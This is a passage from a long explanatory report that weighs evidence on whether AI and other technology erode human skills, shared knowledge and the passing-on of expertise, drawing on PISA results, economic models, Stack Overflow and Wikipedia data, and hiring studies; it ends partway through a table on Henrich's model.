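The OECD's explanation for the fall in reading covers pupils' effort, classroom conditions, reading habits, digital devices and the pandemic, but not AI. The OECD concludes that no single cause explains the fall, and that many small ones probably reinforced one another. Press reports gave simpler explanations. Internazionale's *Teen reading slumps to worst this century* (2026) attributed the results, in its headline, to a surge in screen time, a day before The Star's article about AI.

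The pandemic is an obvious possible cause, since the pupils tested in 2025 were only 10 or 11 when it began, but the length of school closures doesn't predict how much reading scores fell after 2022. Sweden kept its schools open in the spring of 2020, and its reading scores fell by 21 points. Costa Rica and Colombia each closed schools for around 20 weeks, yet scores didn't change significantly in Costa Rica and fell by about nine points in Colombia.

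Worsening attendance may have mattered more than the pandemic school closures. Among fourth-graders in OECD countries, the share who missed school at least once every other week rose from 10.7% in 2019 to 14.8% in 2023. A pupil who gets used to missing school could fall further behind every year, which would help explain why scores kept falling after schools reopened. However, the decline in reading began well before the pandemic.

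The timing of the longer decline fits phones better than AI. Pupils born around 2009 grew up as smartphones spread, and PISA's long decline began in the same period. Among pupils who spent more than an hour a day on devices for leisure at school, those who spent longer scored lower. These are correlations too, and bored or struggling pupils may use their phones more. Total time on devices also fell slightly between 2022 and 2025, when reading scores were falling fastest, although time on social media rose.

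School phone bans haven't produced an obvious recovery. Nearly half of pupils in OECD countries now attend schools that forbid phones on the premises, up from 34% in 2022, and pupils in schools with bans report slightly less distraction. But changes in reading and science scores were no better in countries where bans spread further. Three years may be too short to undo habits formed over a decade, so this is only modest evidence that phones matter less than people think.

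Less practice at reading is perhaps the most direct explanation for the decline. By 2018, more pupils than in 2009 said they read only when they had to. Pupils were also reading less fiction and more short online text. Success rates then fell fastest on questions with long passages. If less practice is the main cause, the decline is a case of never-skilling much like the one people fear from chatbots, which suggests the fear is realistic even if AI didn't cause this decline.

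Migration explains little of the decline. Schools report more pupils who speak another language at home, but the OECD found that changes in the make-up of the pupil population don't account for the overall fall. The Norwegian comparison of brothers suggests the same about an earlier decline.

Teenagers may also be putting less effort into the PISA test. Their scores have no consequences for them, and in most countries pupils in 2025 reported trying less hard than pupils did in 2018 and 2022. More pupils also rushed through the simplest reading questions and got them wrong. OECD publications give the share who did this in 2025 as either 9% or 11%, and both describe a large increase since 2018.

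But direct measures of engagement don't support this as the main explanation. According to the OECD's *Trends in reading scores over three PISA cycles*, reading scores usually fell even more among pupils who took the reading test first, when they were fresh. The questionnaire has a set of statements that includes both "I feel lonely at school" and "I make friends easily at school", and anyone who agrees with both is probably not paying attention. Slightly fewer pupils gave the same answer to every statement in that set than in 2018 or 2022. Steady science scores also suggest that most pupils were still trying.

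A decline in persistence would still do harm. Someone who can understand a long contract but won't finish reading it is no better protected than someone who can't understand it. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, people also gave up more readily on reading questions after losing access to a chatbot. PISA can't show whether the same thing is happening across a whole generation, because the rise in hasty reading is measured only across 2018 to 2025 as a whole.

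The OECD reports correlations between the change in reading scores and many other trends, any of which could easily be blamed for the decline. Reading scores tended to fall further where more pupils said other pupils had threatened them (a correlation of −0.63) and where fewer pupils called themselves curious about many things (0.54). Few people would conclude from the first correlation that bullying is the main reason teenagers read less well. A correlation between AI use and test scores deserves the same caution.

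### Technology and ageing minds

Among older people, the evidence suggests the opposite. Jared Benge and Michael Scullin's 2025 meta-analysis, mentioned earlier, combined 57 studies of more than 400,000 people with an average age of about 69. Those who used computers, smartphones or the internet had 58% lower odds of cognitive impairment. If 20% of non-users were impaired, for example, about 10% of users would be.

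The difference is large, and it remained after researchers adjusted for education, income and health. But healthier people find new devices easier to use, and someone whose memory is starting to fail may give up online banking long before seeing a doctor. Both would make technology look protective even if it had no effect.

Some of the studies followed people for about six years on average and found that technology users declined more slowly. Starting with healthy people makes it less likely that non-users avoided technology because they were ill. It doesn't rule this out, since dementia can develop for ten years or more before a diagnosis, and early symptoms may already put people off unfamiliar software.

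Both bodies of evidence have the same weakness, which is that ability may affect how much people use technology. Weaker pupils may use AI more, which would make AI look harmful, while sharper pensioners use more technology, which makes technology look beneficial. It would be inconsistent to dismiss one correlation for this reason and accept the other. The ageing studies do have the advantage of following some people for years, which PISA doesn't do.

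These studies still offer only limited reassurance about chatbots. Nearly all the technology use they cover came before ChatGPT, and for many people now in their seventies, learning to use a computer was demanding mental exercise, whereas asking a chatbot to write a letter requires much less effort. These people had also finished school decades before they went online, so the studies can't show what happens to a child who has a chatbot while still learning to read and write.

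## Does shared knowledge shrink when people ask machines?

Test scores measure what individuals know, but a society also relies on what people pass on to one another. A programmer who spends an afternoon tracking down a rare bug can post the solution online and spare others the same search. If a chatbot finds the solution instead, the programmer has little reason to post anything. Shared knowledge could therefore shrink even if nobody lost a skill.

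Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) built a mathematical model of this process in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. In their model, AI that improves everyone's decisions today can, in some circumstances, leave people making worse decisions later. Kallel and El Louadi complain that social media posts turned this conditional result into a proof that AI will destroy human knowledge.

### One effort, two kinds of knowledge

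The model separates general knowledge, which is useful to everyone in a community, from context-specific knowledge about one person's case. How a disease works is general, and a patient's symptoms are context-specific. Good decisions need both, and in the model context-specific knowledge is worth nothing on its own. A doctor who has noted every symptom but doesn't understand the disease, for example, can't choose a treatment.

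People acquire both kinds of knowledge through the same effort. A doctor who works through a hard case finds out what is wrong with the patient and also learns a little about the disease, and colleagues pick up that lesson through conversation, articles or the internet. But the doctor does the work for the patient's sake. In the model, each person adds so little to shared knowledge that nobody considers this contribution when deciding how hard to work.

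AI gives people advice about their individual cases. This replaces the part of learning that they do for their own benefit, so they put less effort into learning, and the community loses the shared knowledge that this effort produces as a by-product.

The equations measure knowledge as precision, which is one divided by the variance of a person's errors. Higher precision means smaller errors. A person's precision about their own case is

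Y = 1/σ² + λ_I·e + τ_A

Here 1/σ² measures what the person knows before making any effort, e is effort, λ_I is how much they learn about the case from each unit of effort, and τ_A is the precision of the AI's advice. Each extra unit of precision improves the chance of a good decision by less than the one before, so when the AI's advice is very precise, people gain little by working things out themselves.

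The stock of general knowledge, X, changes from one period to the next like this:

1/X(t+1) = 1/(X(t) + λ_G·E(t)) + Σ²

E(t) is the whole community's effort, and λ_G is the general knowledge each unit of effort yields. That knowledge is added to the stock, which Σ² then reduces because the world changes and old knowledge goes out of date, as when a new disease appears. Each period has a new group of decision-makers, and Acemoglu and his co-authors don't specify how many years a period lasts.

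General knowledge also affects how hard people try to learn. The better doctors understand a disease, the more they gain from examining a patient closely. A community that knows a lot therefore keeps learning, but its members have less reason to learn if that knowledge shrinks.

### A worked example

Here is an example, with invented numbers, of how this can happen. Suppose a decision succeeds only if the person is close enough to the truth on both the general question and their own case. Let σ² and λ_I both be 1, and let Σ² be 0.1. Suppose also that effort e lowers a person's payoff by e²/2, and that the community's effort adds 10e to general knowledge each period.

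Without AI, the community's stock of knowledge settles at about 3.51, with each person making 0.189 units of effort. That effort adds 1.89, which raises the stock to 5.40. Some knowledge then goes out of date, which brings the stock back to 1/(1/5.40 + 0.1), or about 3.51.

Now give everyone an AI with τ_A = 4. Its advice, taken alone, would be close enough about 95% of the time.

| | General knowledge (X) | Effort | Right on general question | Right on own case | Right on both |
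|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 3.5 | 0.19 | 94% | 72% | 68% |
| First period with AI | 3.5 | 0.014 | 94% | 97% | 92% |
| Five periods later | 1.5 | 0.011 | 78% | 97% | 76% |
| Long run | 0.94 | 0.010 | 67% | 97% | 65% |

The first people to use the AI do very well because they combine its advice with general knowledge that earlier people worked to build up. But they also cut their own effort by 93%, so the stock of knowledge starts to shrink. Success doesn't fall below its old level until 13 periods after the AI arrives, so an evaluation before then would find people doing better than they had without it.

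People do save effort, which the model counts as a benefit, but in this example the saving is worth less than two percentage points of success. Welfare, which is the success rate minus a penalty for effort, still ends slightly lower, at 0.650 compared with 0.662 before AI.

This community would have done better with a less accurate AI. With τ_A = 1.5, advice alone would be close enough 78% of the time, and long-run success would be 76%, about the highest possible at any level of precision with these numbers. Acemoglu and colleagues prove, under a mild condition, that welfare always falls once AI passes some level of precision. Improving advice that is already good helps little, while general knowledge becomes more valuable as it shrinks.

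### When decline becomes collapse

In the example, general knowledge falls by almost three quarters and then stops falling. It can collapse, meaning that it shrinks towards zero and can't recover by itself, only if people's effort responds more strongly to changes in the reward for learning. Acemoglu and his co-authors call this response effort elasticity. At an elasticity of 1, as in the example, a 10% smaller reward means 10% less effort. Knowledge can collapse in this way only above an elasticity of 4, where the same change would cut effort by more than a third.

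This threshold comes from what happens when a community knows very little. If its stock of knowledge halves, the effort needed to maintain it falls to about a quarter, because there is less knowledge to go out of date. At an elasticity of 2, people's effort only halves, which is more than enough, so knowledge recovers. At an elasticity of 6, their effort falls to an eighth and knowledge keeps shrinking.

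Above the threshold, there is a tipping point in the stock of general knowledge: a community with more than this amount keeps learning, while one with less loses what it has. As AI becomes more precise, the tipping point rises until no stock is large enough to keep the community learning. Suppose the community in the example had an elasticity of 5 but pooled its knowledge well enough to start from the same stock of 3.5. With the same AI, its success rate after 20 periods would be 48% and still falling, compared with 66% in the original example.

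Low elasticity doesn't prevent a large decline. In the original example, people cut their effort by 93% because the AI removed 93% of the reward for it. As advice becomes more and more precise, general knowledge approaches zero whatever the elasticity. But low elasticity does rule out the trap in which a community knows too little to start learning again.

### Would people really stop learning?

Nobody has measured effort elasticity in the sense the model needs, and Kallel and El Louadi call it "the unmeasured linchpin". They expect it to vary by occupation. Doctors and lawyers may keep learning even when a machine could give them the answer, because they have licences and reputations to protect and face legal liability. People who learn only to finish a task may not keep learning once a machine can do it for them.

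Acemoglu and his co-authors partly accept this, citing compulsory medical training as a rule that keeps effort from falling too far. In its plain-language summary of the paper, *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), the MIT Stone Center likewise expects AI to erode shared knowledge in such professions without eliminating it. But training rules mostly govern the start of a career. Much of a profession's knowledge comes from practitioners puzzling over unusual cases later on, which few rules require.

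An elasticity of 4 would be high compared with other kinds of effort. Economists usually estimate that people change their working hours by less than 1% when their pay changes by 1%. Learning may respond more strongly, since it's easier to skip than work. The chess players' growing reliance on the help button shows that people are tempted to skip it, but doesn't measure the elasticity.

The danger of collapse also depends on how fast knowledge goes out of date. Advice on a programming tool can be wrong within a year, while Euclid's proofs are still valid. Kallel and El Louadi point out that there is no meaningful danger where general knowledge lasts.

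### Machines that add knowledge

In the basic model, AI contributes no new general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi consider this the model's weakest assumption, citing AlphaFold, whose predicted protein structures any biologist can use. They also argue that AI can help people share what they learn, for instance by helping a doctor write up a difficult case for publication. A community could then gain more general knowledge from less effort.

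In an extension of the paper's model, AI adds "synthetic data" to the common stock of knowledge every period. The stock can then no longer fall to zero, though more precise AI advice still lowers it. Acemoglu and his co-authors find this assumption plausible where a machine can check its own results, as in games and formal proofs. Elsewhere, models trained on their own output may get worse.

In the worked example, people end up worse off only if AI adds almost no knowledge. AI would have to supply 93% of what people used to add to keep the stock at 3.5. But if it supplied just over 1%, long-run success would return to 68%, the level before AI, and if it supplied 10%, success would settle at 77%. Other numbers would give other answers, but the assumption that AI adds almost nothing deserves at least as much scrutiny as effort elasticity.

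### The missing grandmothers

The model's decision-makers all belong to the same generation and respond to the same incentives. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that this leaves out the people who do most to preserve knowledge. The essay draws on the theory that humans evolved long lives because grandmothers past childbearing age helped keep their grandchildren alive. Experienced professionals have a similar role when they teach. AI advice about individual cases doesn't remove their reason to teach, because they aren't teaching to solve a case of their own.

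Robbins suggests giving senior practitioners paid jobs checking and correcting AI's output in their fields. In the equations, these people would have the same effect as synthetic data. They would add some general knowledge every period whatever beginners did, so the stock couldn't fall to zero.

This seems right about the next few decades, and today's older experts give a society that time to respond. But they know a lot because they worked hard when they were young. If people now in their twenties learn much less, they will have less to pass on when they are sixty.

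### Less accurate AI or better sharing

The paper's most controversial proposal is for a regulator to make AI advice less accurate on purpose by adding random errors. If a community had already lost too much general knowledge, the regulator would first suspend AI advice until people had rebuilt that knowledge, then allow it again up to a permanent limit.

In the worked example, a limit of 1.5 would raise long-run success from 65% to 76% but lower the first generation's from 92% to 84%. If these were medical decisions, a government would have to tell eight in every hundred patients that their doctors made a mistake for the benefit of people not yet born, and it's hard to imagine voters or doctors accepting that.

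Kallel and El Louadi also raise practical problems. No company wants to make its own product worse, and a country that leads in AI has little reason to agree to a limit. Accuracy has many dimensions, so a regulator would struggle even to define what it was limiting. They think rules for particular professions, or warnings like those on medicines, would be more realistic.

Designers may also be able to preserve users' effort without making the AI less accurate. For example, a medical program could ask for the doctor's diagnosis before showing its own. In the experiment with Turkish pupils, both chatbots ran on the same model, but the one that gave hints did much less harm to later performance. The equations can't represent this difference because they describe advice only by its precision.

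Kallel and El Louadi prefer the paper's other remedy, pooling human knowledge better through public forums, professional networks and open collections of research. In the model, this always raises welfare. In the example, pooling knowledge 25% more effectively would bring long-run success back to 68%. AI could help by finding and summarising what people have written.

Better pooling can't offset AI's effect indefinitely, though. The AI precision a community can withstand before collapse grows only with the logarithm of its capacity to pool knowledge. At an elasticity of 5, a large community would have to multiply that capacity by about 12 to withstand each further unit of precision.

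### Stack Overflow

The best evidence that people share less once they can ask a machine comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compares it with four similar sites. Two were programming sites for Russian and Chinese speakers, many of whom couldn't easily use ChatGPT. The other two covered university-level and research mathematics, which ChatGPT was bad at then.

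Weekly posts on Stack Overflow fell from around 60,000 to 40,000 in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Relative to the other sites, posting was down by an average of 15% over those six months and by about 25% at the end. Weekly posts had already been falling by about 7,000 a year, so the site saw nearly three years' worth of decline in six months.

The number of questions on Stack Overflow has since dropped to fewer than 1,000 a month. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) gives monthly counts from the site's public database.

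| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT's release) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

Questions had fallen by nearly half before ChatGPT existed, so the site already had other problems. They then fell by 99% in less than four years. No comparison group covers that whole period. The fall may also have sped itself up, since a forum that loses users becomes less useful to those who stay. Even so, it's hard to think of anything other than AI that could explain most of the 99% drop.

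Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that the decline in the first six months went beyond easy or repeated questions, whose loss would have removed little knowledge. Readers' votes on posts hardly changed, which suggests that quality hadn't risen as numbers fell, and experts cut back about as much as beginners. A later University of Auckland study followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months and found that those with high reputations were withdrawing at an accelerating rate, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026).

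The remaining questions are harder on average. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) used an AI to sort questions by difficulty. Basic questions fell from about 33% of the total before chatbots to 7% three years later, while advanced ones rose from about 13% to 58%. But the total shrank so much that the number of advanced questions must also have fallen, from roughly 14,000 a month to 2,400, which means people now take most of their difficult problems elsewhere too.

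### Reddit and Wikipedia

Other sites have changed far less. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, compared 26 Reddit forums that give advice on subjects such as law, personal finance and health with 90 hobby forums, where members mostly share photos and projects. In the first six months after ChatGPT's release, posts to the advice forums rose by an estimated 5.1% relative to the hobby forums. The data rule out a fall of more than 3.4%.

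AI-written posts could have hidden a decline in human ones. Ibrahim and Zaki ran detection software on about 274,000 posts and found that the share of AI-written text had risen only two or three percentage points more in the advice forums. That is too little to hide even the smallest decline that earlier research on Reddit reported. They found no such increase in the replies.

They also repeated their analysis for 66 dates before ChatGPT existed and found apparent effects as large as the published ones, because different kinds of forum were already growing or shrinking at different rates. This weakens confidence in the exact figure of 25% for Stack Overflow, since that site may have had troubles that the comparison sites didn't share. But such differences can't explain the loss of 99% of its questions. The Reddit result is limited because its main comparison ends in May 2023, when far fewer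 people used chatbots than today. Programmers may have switched earlier than people with legal or medical questions.

Wikipedia's readership has declined more clearly than its number of writers. The Wikimedia Foundation reported in October 2025 that human page views were about 8% lower than a year before, as Pew Research Center notes. The foundation blames chatbots and AI search summaries. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) tested the effect of search summaries in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*. Google introduced the summaries for all American users in May 2024, but not in the European Union until 2025. Visits from search engines to English articles fell by about 5% relative to the German and French versions of the same articles.

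Only about 40% of the English edition's traffic comes from the United States. If the summaries affected only American readers, visits from search among those readers must have fallen by 12 to 14%. Most readers who stopped clicking through presumably still got the fact they wanted. The foundation is concerned that fewer readers will mean fewer future editors and donors, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*.

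There is little sign so far that ChatGPT has reduced editing on Wikipedia, though most of the research is old. *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (2024) covered 12 languages and found no significant change in the number of editors in seven of them. Three of the five languages where it did change were languages of countries without access to ChatGPT. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025) found that articles resembling ChatGPT's output lost more readers than others did, but the evidence that they also received fewer edits was inconclusive. Acemoglu and his co-authors cite Wikipedia as a case of less reading and less writing, but the evidence for less writing is too weak to support that claim.

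*Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web* (2026) points to a larger shift. It fits a model to Wikipedia's growth before and after ChatGPT's release and estimates that each active editor's contribution to new pages fell by about two thirds, while AI's contribution rose from almost nothing. But the researchers inferred AI's contribution from data on new pages, active editors and page views. They did not count AI-written pages, so their estimate depends on how accurate the model is.

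### Lost, or moved to private chats?

Programmers still run into problems, but they post about them less on Stack Overflow. Kallel and El Louadi note that the reasoning programmers used to post there may now take place in private chats and companies' internal documents, where researchers can't count it. A fall in public posts therefore doesn't prove that people know less or have stopped working things out.

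In a statement reproduced in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), a senior Stack Overflow executive defends the site along these lines, arguing that critics confuse a change in how people get knowledge with its disappearance, since AI models learned from the site's answers and now pass them on. In the company's latest survey, 64% of respondents said they visited less often for simple questions, and some said they came to check AI's answers. More than 30,000 people took part, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), but people who have abandoned the site are unlikely to respond.

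The defence works for old knowledge, because millions of existing answers are still online and an AI that repeats them is probably more convenient than a search. It works less well for problems that nobody had in 2022. When a programming tool changes, somebody has to discover what broke and tell others, and 969 questions a month can't cover many of these problems.

Some of this knowledge still reaches other people through the AI companies. If a user tells a chatbot that its first suggestion failed and the second worked, the company can use that to improve its next model, and millions of users may benefit. But del Rio-Chanona and her co-authors point out that the company owns these records. Rivals and researchers can't use them, so a common resource becomes private, and the company with the most users gains an advantage. Other experts also can't correct an answer given in a private chat.

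Activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, also suggests that some of their exchange is disappearing from public view. *Coding Alone?* followed the same people over time and found that the link between their output and their participation in public discussion and review has weakened. Contact between people who work on different projects, which helps solutions spread from one project to another, declined less than other kinds.

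AI's help with programming has improved enormously since 2022, even as people left Stack Overflow. If programming had lost knowledge that AI depends on, that help should have got worse. This is a serious difficulty for the simplest form of the paper's model, although programming may be an unusually favourable case. A computer can quickly test whether code works, so a language model can learn from its own attempts, much as in the paper's extension on synthetic data. Nobody can check advice about a rare illness or a family dispute so quickly. Shared knowledge in those fields is more at risk if people stop contributing, but the Reddit forums that cover them showed no decline.

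### Do ideas become more alike?

Shared knowledge depends on how much people contribute and on whether they make the same mistakes. Acemoglu and his co-authors assume that each person's mistakes are independent, so they cancel out when a large group's contributions are added up. But people who consult the same chatbot may make the same mistakes, which wouldn't cancel out.

Averaging many estimates helps much less when their errors are even slightly similar. The average of 100 independent estimates has a tenth of the typical error of one estimate. If the errors have a correlation of 0.1, the average of 100 estimates is only about as accurate as the average of nine independent ones. A community whose members' errors become more similar could therefore write as much as before and still learn less from it.

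The evidence that AI makes people's ideas more alike is thin. Acemoglu and his co-authors cite the MIT essay experiment, in which the essays of people who used ChatGPT were much more alike than those of other participants. The experiment's weaknesses apply here too, though similarity between essays is easier to measure than brain connectivity. They also cite a 2023 study by Jakesch and colleagues, in which writing with an AI affected people's opinions as well as their text. In the experiment on metaphors for time, models from several companies kept producing the same two, which suggests that choosing a different chatbot may not help much.

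None of this shows that a whole society's ideas have become more uniform. People read one another's work, argue about it and have different experiences to write about, and an experiment with one essay question excludes most of that. A chatbot can also introduce someone to views that nobody around them holds.

Relying on one system for everything may be worse than using several specialised ones. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, modelled an AI that learns from people's beliefs and also influences them. In every setting they considered, AIs trained on local or topic-specific data improved what people learned. Replacing these with a single global AI made people's beliefs less accurate on at least one subject. When an AI updated too quickly, no way of weighting its training data reliably improved learning.

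## Can expertise be passed on when machines do the beginners' work?

Much of what experts know never reaches a forum or a textbook, because they can't easily put it into words. A surgeon knows how hard to pull on a piece of tissue, and a senior lawyer can sense when the other side is ready to settle. Economists call this tacit knowledge, and beginners mostly pick it up by working beside people who have it. Junior lawyers review documents and junior bankers build spreadsheets, and in return they see how their seniors handle the difficult parts, which they eventually take over.

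This only works while the seniors need help. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, describes two professions in which they now need less. One senior banker preferred software for financial analysis because five junior analysts given the same task gave five different answers. In surgery, senior doctors now use robotic systems for work that trainees once did by hand. A chief of surgery complained that new surgeons had only seen procedures done: "Watching a movie doesn't make you an actor." These are anecdotes from fieldwork, so they don't show how common the problem is.

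A firm that automates junior work keeps the savings but bears only part of the cost. Consider a law firm whose trainees used to pay their way by reviewing documents. Software now does the reviewing, so training someone costs the firm a net $100,000. A fully trained lawyer brings $150,000 in extra profit to whichever firm employs them, but only four in ten trainees stay. The firm can expect to get back $60,000, so it stops training, although the training is worth more than it costs. Few graduates could pay the $100,000 themselves. (The figures are invented.)

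Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, adds that managers may not notice that their firm is losing the ability to train successors. Wages are among the most visible costs in a firm's accounts, but this ability doesn't appear there, and good AI output makes it look as if the firm still has the skill. The paper is a conceptual argument without new data. Professions also have ways to address the problem, such as compulsory training posts, public funding, and contracts that make people repay their training costs if they leave early.

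### Ide's model

Ide turned this argument into a model of economic growth. In the model, people spend 20 years as novices and 20 as experts. Experts can't produce anything until novices or machines have done the routine tasks. With each task, a novice meets and learns from a randomly chosen expert. When novices become experts, their skill equals that of the best expert they met or the quality of an idea of their own, whichever is higher. Novices who do fewer tasks meet fewer experts, so the best one they meet is likely to be less skilled.

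Novices accept low pay in exchange for training, but they have no savings, so they can't pay an employer to train them. An employer may therefore choose a cheap machine over a novice, even when the training would be worth far more to the novice than the machine saves the employer.

The economy ends up in one of three conditions, depending on the cost of machines and how much people know at the start. If machines are expensive, novices do most of the routine work and the economy grows as fast as it can. With moderate automation, knowledge still grows, but more slowly. With extensive automation, novices meet so few experts that tacit knowledge erodes and the economy stagnates.

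To estimate the size of the effect, Ide starts from annual growth of 2% and assumes that 65% of it comes from people passing on tacit knowledge.

| | 5% of entry-level tasks automated | 30% automated |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in annual growth | 0.05 percentage points | 0.35 percentage points |
| Output after 10 years, compared with no automation | 0.7 to 1.2% higher | 7 to 12% higher |
| Output after 100 years, compared with no automation | 3 to 4% lower | 16 to 20% lower |

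By these figures, the economy in the 30% case would stay ahead for roughly 35 to 50 years before falling behind, so most of the people who decide to automate would have retired by then.

Ide calls these back-of-the-envelope calculations, and they depend heavily on the 65% share. If the true share were half that, the larger loss under Ide's formula would be about 0.08 points a year instead of 0.35. The estimate also leaves out any new junior jobs AI creates and any boost it gives to innovation, either of which could outweigh the loss.

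In a later revision of the paper, every novice still finds a job, but the best experts hire fewer of them, so some novices learn from weaker mentors and growth slows anyway. The result can reverse if automation frees so much of the best experts' time that they take on many more projects, because they may then hire more novices than before.

### Are firms hiring fewer beginners?

The most detailed evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), in which Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. They followed the same firms, which had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how much of the work language models could do and divided them into fifths.

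Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in the other jobs (0.89 ÷ 1.10 is about 0.81). The shortfall was 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

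Employment of young workers in jobs exposed to AI fell mainly because firms hired fewer young people. Those already in such jobs left or lost them less often than before. The falls were also concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use it to support their own work.

Many other things changed in 2022. Interest rates rose sharply, technology firms stopped hiring after expanding too fast during the pandemic, and remote work may have made employers less willing to take on people who need supervision. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations. Leaving out computer occupations made almost no difference, and leaving out technology firms had only a small effect. The table shows the gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths for workers aged 22 to 25. It uses a slightly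 different sample of firms that goes back to 2018.

| What the comparison allows for | Gap |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | −18 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 |
| Remote work | −15 |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | −9 |
| All three | −8 (could be chance) |

So interest rates explain very little of the gap, but education could explain half of it. The education result is hard to interpret. AI is best at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, so controlling for education may remove part of AI's own effect. Or something else, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt graduate jobs.

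The pandemic also distorts the trend. Exposed jobs for young people grew unusually fast until mid-2020, by 13 points relative to the least exposed, and have since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the boom, and the other 17 or so took exposed jobs below their earlier level. The decline continued long after interest rates had peaked.

The gap is much smaller in national data, which is a bigger reason for doubt. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13 points in the payroll records but only two in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and those two points could be chance. ADP's clients in the sample are larger than average and have more workers in exposed occupations. The same three economists add in a summary of the research, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), that their estimates have become more sensitive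 to the method when they allow for each firm's overall changes in hiring.

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) looked at unemployment instead. Because many graduates enter the job market every summer, Fairlie and Wu compared June to August 2026 with the same months in the previous four years. Unemployment among recent graduates didn't jump, and it didn't rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate didn't rise significantly either.

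Both results could be right. A graduate who hoped to become a programmer and now manages a shop is missing from the exposed jobs but isn't unemployed. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, likewise suggest that AI may be slowing hiring rather than raising unemployment. But slower hiring should affect first-time jobseekers most, so the unemployment result counts against a large effect so far. Firms have probably cut some junior office jobs, and AI is a plausible cause, but nobody has yet shown how much of the fall it explains.

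### Why fewer juniors needn't mean fewer experts

Most beginners never become leading experts, so a profession can take on fewer of them without losing expertise. If one in five used to reach the top level and 11% fewer people now start, the profession would produce as many experts as before if the success rate rose from 20% to about 22.5%. That could happen if firms turn away the weakest applicants, or if new hires spend less time on drudgery and more with clients. Ide's revision includes an extension in which beginners learn nothing from some routine tasks, and automating those tasks doesn't reduce the skill passed on.

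The losses could also be worse than the job numbers show, because what beginners learn depends on where they start. Ide cites research by Jaime Arellano-Bover, who found that people who left education during bad economic times studied for longer but had lower skills as adults. This seems to be partly because fewer of them started at large firms, where young workers' skills grow faster. If AI pushes graduates into jobs where they learn less, employment figures won't show it. Nobody has yet tracked where the young people missing from AI-exposed jobs went.

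### Trainee doctors

These two problems are separate in medicine, because doctors can't qualify without a training post. Trainees therefore keep their places, and the worry is about what they still do themselves. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 85.5% of graduate medical trainees used AI tools for work such as clinical decisions or research, but 97.1% had received no formal instruction in AI. It also describes a second-year trainee who used AI to write a flawless patient note but struggled to explain the reasoning in it.

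Beginners have difficulty noticing this. In a study of 157 first-year medical students working with simulated patients, at least 95% overestimated their performance. In another experiment, medical students made less accurate diagnoses when an AI gave them misleading explanations than when they got no explanation, and their confidence stopped reflecting whether they were right. An experienced doctor might have caught the errors in the explanations.

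Tsim and colleagues want trainees to sort each task before opening a chatbot. AI could do some tasks and support the trainee's judgement in others. An experienced doctor would teach the tasks that AI can't do or that trainees must learn to do themselves. The proposal is sensible but untested, and it asks trainees to judge their own competence, which the study of 157 suggests they do poorly. Supervisors would probably have to do the sorting at first.

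AI could also take over some of the experts' teaching. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied customer-support staff whose software suggested replies based on the best agents' work. Staff who had used the software for a while were still faster than before when it went offline, so they had apparently learned from it. Customer support is much simpler than surgery, but this is direct evidence that a machine can pass on skills that workers learned by experience. Ide also finds that such tools can partly make up for lost apprenticeships. But novices who can get an expert's answer on demand have less reason to learn how to reach it, which is close to the mechanism in the knowledge-collapse model.

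### How many learners a difficult skill needs

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich suggested in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004) that the number of learners might itself affect whether a skill survives. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago, leaving a population of a few thousand. Archaeologists found that its people later stopped making bone tools and largely stopped eating fish. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had a much simpler set of tools than Aboriginal people on the mainland. Henrich argued that the population had become too small to maintain its most difficult skills.

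In the model, everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person of the last one. Most do worse, because copying is hard. A few do better, through luck or a useful mistake, and the best of them becomes the model for the next generation. With more people trying, somebody is more likely to match or beat the old master. Average skill changes in each generation by

−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

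N is the number of learners, α is how far a typical attempt falls short of the master, and β is how widely attempts vary. The constant 0.577 comes from the distribution Henrich assumed. Skill holds steady when the expression equals zero, that is, when ln N = α/β − 0.577.

For a skill with α/β = 8, ln N must be at least 7.423, so the skill needs about 1,670 learners. Here is what happens in a community of 5,000 as people stop learning the skill.

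| Share who stop learning | Learners left | Change in average skill per generation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | +1.09β |
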